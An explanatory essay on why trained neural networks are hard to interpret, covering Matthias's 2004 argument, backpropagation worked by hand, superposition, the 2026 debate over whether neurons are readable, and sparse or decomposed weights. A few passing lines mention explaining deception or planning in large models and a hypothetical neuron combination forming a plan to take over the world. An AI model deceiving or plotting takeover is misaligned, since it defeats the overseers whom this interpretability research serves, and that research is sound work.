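# Why trained neural networks are hard to read, why learning systems make errors, and how their behaviour is inferred by experiment

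## How a network stores what it learns, and the argument that it cannot be inspected

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one simple computing unit, or neuron, affects another it is connected to. Programmers write a training procedure, sometimes in fewer than a hundred lines of code, instead of choosing the weights themselves. The procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Whatever the network has learned from the examples is stored somewhere in its weights. A classroom network may have a dozen weights, while the largest language models have trillions.

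In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this way of storing knowledge has three consequences: nobody can read the knowledge directly, the maker of a machine that learns by trial and error has to permit errors, and the only way to find out how such a machine behaves is to experiment on it. Matthias used these claims to argue that for some harms, no person can justly be blamed. But the claims are about engineering, and their truth doesn't depend on any view about blame.

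### Knowledge in a list of rules

Matthias compared networks with expert systems, programs that store the knowledge of human specialists as if–then rules. A famous example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question it. Its Rule 009 is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is Neisseria. The developers assembled every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule in words a doctor could follow.

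MYCIN could also print the reasons for its questions. If the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the conclusion that depended on the answer. Typing HOW about one of those conditions displayed the rules used to establish it, or a reminder that the doctor had supplied the fact in answer to, for example, question 11.

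Correcting the system worked the same way. A companion program let an expert trace a wrong diagnosis back to a faulty rule, then change or delete that rule. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that even searched for missing knowledge in the rules of ONCOCIN, an adviser for a Stanford cancer clinic. In one example, the dose of a drug depended on three conditions with two possible values each, which makes eight situations. The program listed all eight in a table and found two that no rule covered and another in which two rules gave different doses. It also drafted a missing rule in English, with the dose left blank for the expert.

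Expert systems could still contain errors. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a fully debugged rule base, and their checker needed a person to discard meaningless combinations such as pregnant men. But someone who suspected an error could look for it in the rules.

### One lesson in a network of eleven weights

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what replaces the list. Gurari (2025), in *Training Neural Networks with Gradient Descent*, uses one that predicts whether a student will earn a B or better. Its three inputs are the fractions of assignments completed, readings read and lectures watched. They feed two neurons, A and B, called "hidden" because they lie between input and output. A and B feed one output neuron. Each neuron also receives a constant input of 1, whose weight is called the "bias". Including the biases, the network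 has eleven weights.

Take a student who did all the assignments, read nothing and watched every lecture, so that the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections and adds up the results. For hidden neuron A the sum is

(1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.5) − 0.4 = −0.7.

The neuron then squeezes this sum into the range between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives 0.332. The same arithmetic gives 0.525 for hidden neuron B. The output neuron combines the two:

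(0.332 × −0.3) + (0.525 × −0.2) + 0.1 = −0.105,

which the squeezing function turns into 0.474. The numbers 0.332, 0.525 and 0.474 are activations. They belong to this student, and another student would produce different ones from the same weights.

Now suppose that the student did earn a B, so that the right output was 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.474)², or 0.277. Training has to make it smaller, and the usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, the procedure calculates how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. That quantity is the gradient for the weight. The procedure then moves the weight the opposite way:

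new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to get all these gradients efficiently, by starting at the output and working backwards through the network with the chain rule of calculus. In the example, the error signal at the output neuron is −(1 − 0.474) × 0.474 × (1 − 0.474), or −0.131 (leaving out a constant factor of 2, which makes no difference to the method). Multiplying it by the activation of A gives a gradient of −0.0435 for the connection from A to the output. With a learning rate of 0.9, that weight goes from −0.3 to −0.261. The signal then passes back through the old weight of −0.3 to the connections further down, where it is much weaker. This is the whole network before and after one step:

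| Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments to A | 0.2 | 0.192 |
| Readings to A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lectures to A | −0.5 | −0.508 |
| Bias of A | −0.4 | −0.408 |
| Assignments to B | −0.3 | −0.306 |
| Readings to B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lectures to B | 0.2 | 0.194 |
| Bias of B | 0.2 | 0.194 |
| A to output | −0.3 | −0.261 |
| B to output | −0.2 | −0.138 |
| Bias of output | 0.1 | 0.218 |

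Nine of the eleven weights have changed. The other two did not because they multiply the readings, which were 0 for this student. For the same student, the network now outputs about 0.515 instead of 0.474, so the step helped.

No single row of the table stores the fact that a student with this record earned a B. The training step also changes the predictions for students who were not in the training data. A student who read everything but did no assignments and watched no lectures would have scored 0.459 before the step and would score 0.502 after it. If the college predicts a B for any score above 0.5, this one example has reversed the prediction for a very different student. An editor can delete Rule 009 from MYCIN without changing the other rules. There is no equivalent way to delete an example from the network, because every later example changes the same eleven numbers again.

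### Training, use and trial and error

Most engineers train a network, then fix its weights before putting it into use. A network with fixed weights is called a frozen model. Its activations still change with every input, but its weights stay the same. In continual learning, the weights keep changing, either during use or through repeated updates on new data, so earlier test results may no longer describe the network's behaviour.

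The grade example also depended on somebody who knew the right answer, but in reinforcement learning nobody supplies it. The system takes an action, receives a number that measures how well things went, and changes its weights so that actions with good results become more likely. Since it can only learn the value of an action by trying it, it must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one it knows. This trial and error is called exploration.

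Elevators are Matthias's favourite illustration, and they are also a real case. About a decade before he wrote, Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. The buttons and the rough positions of the cars alone give more than 10²² possible states, far too many for a table listing the best action in each. So they stored the controller's estimates in networks with 47 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and two outputs, one for stopping at the next floor and one for passing it. The controller chose between these actions at random, with a higher probability for the one with the better estimate, and the choice became less random as training went on. The aim was to minimise the sum of the squared waiting times, which gives one very long wait more weight than several short ones.

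When everyone was heading down to the lobby, the best version kept passengers waiting 14.7 seconds on average, against 21.4 seconds for a method similar to those in many actual elevators. Training it took 60,000 hours of elevator time, or nearly seven years. A workstation simulated all of that in four days, so the bad early choices affected no real passengers.

### Matthias's argument, step by step

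Matthias begins by contrasting networks with expert systems, which keep their knowledge as distinct symbols that people can inspect and correct at any time. A network has no such list or "catalog", only a set of weights, possibly a very large one, which he holds nobody can interpret directly. In his view, people therefore cannot see what information the network contains or, more importantly, what information it lacks. The ONCOCIN checker could find the two situations without a rule because they appeared as gaps in a table. A network has no such gaps. The eleven weights above produce a score for any three numbers, including ones that describe no possible student.

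The remaining option is to test the network from outside, by applying test patterns and inferring from the outputs what it has learned. Matthias compares this to examinations and psychological tests, which societies invented because nobody can look into another person's head.

Matthias then adds learning during use. His example is an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators, where a week-long conference is held on floor 34. A good control system will start to leave idle cars waiting at that floor, and must stop when the conference ends. Matthias argues that only a system that learns on the job can do this, so training and production are no longer separate phases. This also undermines testing, because the knowledge being tested keeps changing. In his other elevator example, a learning elevator strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss a meeting.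 The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but the proof does not cover errors made along the way, such as this one. A manufacturer that wants the system to keep improving cannot remove such errors and must, in Matthias's words, "explicitly permit them".

In a footnote, he answered the obvious objection that statistics can bound the errors. Knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their optimum does not guarantee that any particular elevator will not make an error, so he did not think the figure useful for deciding who is responsible. That may be true, but the figure is quite useful to somebody choosing an elevator.

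The parts of this argument can be judged separately. The claim about unreadable knowledge applies to frozen models too. One of Matthias's other examples, a network that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images, makes wrong diagnoses without any exploration in the clinic. The claim that the maker must permit errors depends heavily on learning during use, and the elevator example fits it poorly because Crites and Barto did the exploring in simulation, before any building was involved. Matthias could answer that no simulator would have contained the conference on floor 34. How much that matters depends on how far the new traffic differs from the old. Controllers trained only on downward traffic still had shorter average waits than every rival method after Crites and Barto added passengers going up, although in the busiest version the share of passengers waiting more than a minute rose from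 under 0.1% to about 2.4%.

### What it can mean to read a network

Whether the knowledge is readable depends on what counts as reading, and at least four different things go under that name.

The weakest form of inspection is listing the network's numbers, which anyone with access to the file can do for a network of any size. The table above is a complete and exact listing.

Explaining one output is harder. For the first student, before the training step, hidden neuron A contributed −0.100 to the final sum, B contributed −0.105 and the bias added 0.1. These fully account for the output of 0.474, but they are an odd sort of explanation. MYCIN answered WHY in medical terms, whereas no ordinary word describes neuron A, which responds positively to assignments and readings and negatively to lectures.

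Another aim is to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. Reading the network in this sense would mean knowing its output, at least roughly, without running it. Running it on each new input is always possible, but that is Matthias's test pattern again.

The most demanding sense is a guarantee that some behaviour is absent, which happens to be possible for the small network. Activations of its hidden neurons always lie between 0 and 1, and after the training step both connections to the output have negative weights, so the final sum can never exceed the bias of 0.218. Hence no student, whatever their record, can score above 0.555. This follows from three of the weights, without any tests.

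Some trained networks can be read, as Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986. They trained a network to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. They could then work out from the weights how it did this. Inputs in mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero and left both hidden neurons off, which let the output come on. The sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no two different half-rows produced the same sum. Any asymmetrical row therefore left a remainder, which switched on one of the hidden neurons and suppressed the output. This explains the network's output for all 64 rows. In a larger network, which learned the relationships in two family trees, they found one hidden neuron that separated English people from Italian ones and another that tracked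 generations. They had shrunk every weight slightly after each change to make the weights easier to interpret.

Matthias blamed the principles of network architecture, which seems too strong, because the symmetry detector works by the same principles but is much smaller. Size matters partly because the number of possible inputs grows so quickly, and partly because large networks may store many overlapping features in the same neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition. His complaint that people cannot see what a network lacks is closest to the demand for a guarantee, which is also the demand that size makes hardest to meet.

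*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two ways of studying a network. Behavioural interpretability treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and weights that produce the outputs. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic work is guided by the belief that networks can be described in a way humans can understand. Matthias wrote nearly the opposite. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have reverse-engineered several well-defined behaviours, but describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a modest language model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in the largest systems.

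Three separate claims therefore each need their own test: that a network's knowledge cannot be read, that its errors cannot be avoided, and that experiments are needed to learn how it behaves. The discussion below takes them one at a time, beginning with how much anyone can learn from a single weight.

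## Why a single weight says little, and whether neurons say more

In the grade network, the weight from lectures to hidden neuron A was −0.5 before the training step, so watching more lectures lowered A. The weight from A to the output was also negative, so lowering A raised the predicted grade. Along the path through B, lectures lowered the prediction. The −0.5 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether lectures raise or lower the predicted grade. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the same difficulty in large networks, where researchers understand the arithmetic exactly, since each neuron does only simple sums, but not why the sums produce the behaviour they see.

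### Different weights, same network

Even the sign of that weight is arbitrary. Flip the sign of everything that feeds neuron A, so that its weights of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.5 become −0.2, −0.4 and 0.5, and its bias goes from −0.4 to 0.4. For the student in the example, A's sum is now 0.7 instead of −0.7, and its activation is 0.668 instead of 0.332. To make up for this, change the weight from A to the output from −0.3 to 0.3, and the output bias from 0.1 to −0.2. The final sum is

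(0.668 × 0.3) + (0.525 × −0.2) − 0.2 = −0.105,

the same as before. It stays the same for every other student too, because flipping the sign of a neuron's sum turns an activation of a into 1 − a, and the new output bias absorbs the difference. So the weight from lectures to A can be −0.5 or 0.5 in networks that give identical predictions.

Swapping all of neuron A's weights with neuron B's also leaves the network's output unchanged, because the output neuron only adds up what it receives. A layer with H hidden neurons has H! possible orders, where H! means H × (H − 1) × … × 1. The grade network has two. The 20 hidden neurons in Crites and Barto's elevator controller have about 2.4 billion billion, all of which would run the elevators in the same way. If two teams train the same design from different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect the seventh weight in one network to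 correspond to the seventh weight in the other.

Many newer networks use a simpler function than the squeezing one. The best known is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative sum into 0. The weights of a ReLU neuron can also be rescaled without changing what it passes on, so a large weight is not necessarily an important one. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of (3 × 2) + (4 × −1) = 2, so the neuron passes on 2 × 3 = 6. If the incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and the outgoing weight is divided by 10, the sum becomes 20, the outgoing weight becomes 0.3, and the neuron still passes on 6. For inputs of 1 and 4, the sum is −2 in the first version and −20 in the second, and both pass on 0. Any positive number works as well as 10, provided the neuron's bias is multiplied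 by it too, and each neuron can have its own number.

The rescaling preserves the 2 to −1 ratio of the two incoming weights, and the product of the first incoming weight and the outgoing weight remains 6. Relations between weights also explained the symmetry detector, the one network in the earlier examples that people could read from its weights. Rumelhart and colleagues understood it from ratios of 1 : 2 : 4 and from matching weights of opposite sign, and no weight in it meant much without the others.

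### Three features in two neurons

A network would be easiest to read if each concept had its own neuron, but this uses neurons inefficiently. Ten neurons that are each on or off can represent only ten concepts this way, although they can form 1,024 different patterns. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many concepts. The family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues had only six neurons to represent 24 people. It was still partly readable because some of those neurons sorted people by categories that have names, such as nationality and generation.

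Other neurons seem to have no such theme. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the overlapping storage mentioned earlier, which would let a network hold more features than it has neurons. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French".)

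For example, two neurons could represent three features of a text: it is in French, it is about cooking, and it contains a date. The activations of the two neurons are a pair of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on paper. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, like clock hands pointing at 3, 11 and 7. French is (1, 0), cooking is (−1/2, 0.87) and date is (−1/2, −0.87), where 0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded. If a text has several features, the network adds their arrows.

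The next layer reads a feature back out by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow, adding the products, and applying ReLU to the sum.

| Features present | Activations | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cooking | (1/2, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

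When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the unwanted −1/2s. When two are active, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Each neuron is hard to interpret on its own. The first responds to all three features, and a value of −1/2 there could mean cooking or a date.

Whether sharing neurons reduces the error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or three of them then coincide in about 3 texts out of 10,000, and the squared error, summed over the three readouts, averages about 0.00015. Giving French and cooking a neuron each and ignoring dates fails on every text with a date, so the average error is 0.01, which is 66 times as large. If each feature is present in half of all texts, sharing produces an average error of 0.56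 and ignoring dates produces 0.5, so sharing is worse.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that networks can learn this trade-off through training alone. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct the list with ReLU. When the features were often present, the networks kept about as many as they had neurons and dropped the rest, but when the features were rare, they stored extra ones, often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. A pentagon holds five features in two neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes such a network as a small one simulating a bigger one, with more noise the more features it stores.

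These experiments show that networks can store features this way, but not whether large networks do, or how much. The evidence on that question came mostly from looking at neurons.

### The evidence that neurons were a jumble

Cammarata now thinks the field misread that evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he re-examines the best-known cases, including several he worked on.

A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, used it as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. The paper also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs in the next layer, from which a later neuron might recover it. In the last layer of InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret.

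Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model on a rubric that went up to 14 points. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The same year Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real values. About 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

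Because of results like these, many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large list. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), sparse autoencoders revealed curve detectors that no individual neuron in the early layers had shown, filling gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to name.

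### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026 and called it a working hypothesis. He argues that the neurons were mostly readable all along, and that researchers had poor tools, badly designed networks and the wrong expectations.

Cammarata starts with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face has a V shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. These additional cases test the V-shape description better than the cats and cars do, because anyone can invent a theme for two pictures after seeing them. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October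 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

As for the car among the dogs, he went looking for a later neuron that picked the car out again, and found none. In his view the network wasn't hiding anything, only reusing a pattern that cars and dogs have in common. He knows of no second published circuit of the same shape. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together produce a given behaviour.)

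His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts. A small network had a single car neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, the small versions' neurons should have been hard to interpret.

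This is good evidence that the mess in the last layer of the original was an accident of its design. It doesn't show what happens in every other layer or network, and the hidden curve detectors suggest that reading one neuron at a time is not enough.

Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization to explain the neurons that still seem to mix things. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to things close to what it already detects, and then to things close to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might look arbitrary to someone who hadn't watched it develop. Superposition predicts that things share a neuron because they rarely appear together, whereas recursive generalization predicts that they share one because the network treats them as similar.

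In another case, Cammarata found a neuron in a leading language model that fired on seemingly unrelated inputs: "pr", strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and some Bengali. The strings, once decoded, were words containing "pr".

He then reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit considers both of these "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

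Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a passage on how Cammarata's view of neurons changed. He used to picture them as nouns, one for cars and another for curves. Now he sees each one as a kind of gate that lets some information through to a region of the network and holds other information back. On this view, asking whether a neuron has one meaning is almost the wrong question.

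### What counts as one job

The blogger thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures, reported in the news as a jump, measure different things. In 2023 a neuron counted as interpretable if a short description let GPT-4 predict its activations closely. In 2026 a pole counted if it had one main function. The scoring method can change such figures a great deal. When Bills and colleagues scored their explanations only on random passages, leaving out those on which a neuron fired most strongly, the share of neurons scoring above 0.7 fell from 1.7% to about 0.2%.

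One comparison holds the model constant. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. So most of the jump must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both, rather than from newer models having clearer neurons. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

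Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks leniency plays a large part. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. He objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's research on sparse networks, was also less impressed than the essay's admirers. One observer quoted by thezvi noticed that people outside the field were treating it as a historic event while interpretability researchers, including Gao, called it "fine".

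Loose definitions are a serious worry because a clever person can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional gives the invented example of a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, which are all products of Italy. That theme could be a real insight into how a network organises things, or the reader could be imposing it on the list. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead breaks a neuron's triggers into separate conditions, each of which a test could prove wrong, before grouping them by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a basic version of the method found about five groups per neuron. If a neuron grew from "iy" to "do it yourself", Cammarata could call that one job and *NeuronScope* might well call it two, without disagreeing about any fact.

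A better test of a description is whether it predicts when the neuron fires. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model then read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative, because even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would be enough to tell its passages from random ones. Passages about neighbouring states would be harder.

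The other two tests were more demanding. In one, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. In the other, new texts written from the descriptions made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which vague descriptions couldn't have done. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic, and they claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

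Most neurons are slightly active most of the time, and these weak activations are much harder to describe than strong ones. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. In the samples he has examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

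Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter by removing them. With the weakest 92.2% of activations gone, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. But the loss is an average over a huge amount of ordinary text. If a model behaves dangerously on one passage in a million, that passage barely affects the average, so we can't tell from the 2.9% whether weak activations contribute to the dangerous behaviour.

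### Asking what a neuron adds instead of what sets it off

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) removed part of this argument by asking what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. In a language model, an active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that the later layers read. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool and the author look unrelated, and an automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John.

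By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of a model.

The idea of distributed storage has held up better than the idea of superposition. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so they think the fact is spread out but still readable. This is closer to the family trees of 1986 than to the clock hands, because the pattern covers many neurons and each makes some sense alone.

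In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them to detect it. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

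### Combinations, and the neurons left over

Nanda's deeper objection is that even a short, correct description of every neuron would not guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his deliberately silly example: a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Both descriptions would be correct, but neither would reveal the plan. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind that the audit covered, and so more than a trillion pairs of them, not counting larger groups.

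Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword, because each neuron people understand limits what its neighbours can be doing. He even thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague like deception. His most ambitious suggestion is that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which he labels highly speculative.

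Nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4% of poles, which is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles, since each of the 1.6 million neurons has two. This hardly matters to somebody who wants to know roughly how the model handles French recipes, but it would matter a great deal to Matthias, who wanted to know what a network lacks, because what worried him might be among those poles.

The choice of texts also limits the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and lists kinds of input that could give different results: gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, attempts to trick it into misbehaving, and odd strings known to make models malfunction. Researchers mostly want interpretability for these unusual inputs, since they can simply observe what a model does with ordinary text.

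Rumelhart and colleagues could work out from the symmetry detector's weights what it would do with all 64 inputs. Researchers who describe a neuron in Qwen usually start from passages that make it fire, so they are still applying test patterns, but to a neuron instead of the whole network. This is an advance on Matthias's position because a neuron is much smaller to test, but it is still far from reading knowledge off a list.

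### Making the weights themselves readable

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, reported an experiment in which an AI seemed to work directly with a network's weights, skipping the neurons. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without using ordinary training to find the edits. Astra changed roughly 130,000 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

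The model had not become much better at mathematics, however. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the original got stuck repeating itself on 93% of the problems until it ran out of space, and the edit cut this to 33.1%. With its long "thinking" mode off, as it is by default, the unedited model already scores 44 to 52%. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely gets stuck, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Finding a small set of weights that stops a model from looping is still impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra understands those weights, because gradient descent also makes useful changes to weights without understanding them.

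A different idea is to split the weights into simpler parts that people can understand. Take a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 2 × (first input) + 1 × (second input), and the second is 1 × (first input) + 2 × (second input). Its four weights are the sum of two simpler sets:

| Weight | Whole | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
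| Second input to first output | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| First input to second output | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second input to second output | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the inputs are equal, say 1 and 1, part 2 contributes nothing and part 1 turns them into 3 and 3. If they are opposite, say 1 and −1, part 1 contributes nothing and part 2 passes them through unchanged. The layer triples whatever its two inputs have in common and leaves their difference unchanged. No single weight shows this, because both parts contribute to each of the four weights.

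Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for such splits automatically. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, require that the parts add up to the original weights, that any given input need as few of them as possible, and that each part be as simple as possible. They tested the method on toy networks where they already knew the right answer. In a network that stored five features in two neurons, it found five parts, one for each feature. So it may still be possible to separate the weights by feature when superposition makes the neurons unreadable.

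The first version took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) improved it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by training a helper to predict which parts the network can do without for each input. The procedure switches those parts off at random and corrects the split whenever the output changes. This worked on somewhat larger networks, though still toy ones. Someone still has to name the parts, which took a little algebra in the example above and could take a lot of work in a language model.

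The remaining option is to build a network that is readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. (A transformer is the design behind almost all current language models.) After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

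The models learned to write Python, a programming language in which a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Gao and colleagues traced how a model does this. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, another component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the text ends. The model then outputs the matching mark. To check this, the team replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, and the model could still do the task. It failed when they instead removed the few connections in the circuit.

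Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It decides by detecting opening brackets and averaging the signal over the text so far. A long list dilutes the average, and when they tried long lists, the model closed them with too few brackets. They had found the error by reading the network before they tested it, which Matthias thought in 2004 could not be done with a neural network.

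The sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, but their circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Larger sparse models have a better trade-off between ability and readability. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest language models have trillions. They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, and described those results as preliminary.

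## What has been proved about short and complete explanations

Each circuit that Gao and colleagues traced explains one behaviour of a small model. A complete explanation would cover everything a model does, and Matthias would need one to find out what a network lacks. Even the shortest one might be too long for anyone to read, or a short one might exist but take too much computation to find or check. Theorists have proved results about both possibilities, but several of these results are weaker than they sound.

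### The shortest program

To prove that an explanation has to be long, one needs a measure of length that doesn't depend on how wordy the author is. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so those two million characters have very low complexity. A long record of coin tosses usually has no description shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much.

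The choice of programming language hardly matters, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. A bigger drawback is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The measure is useful in proofs, but nobody can find its value for a particular language model.

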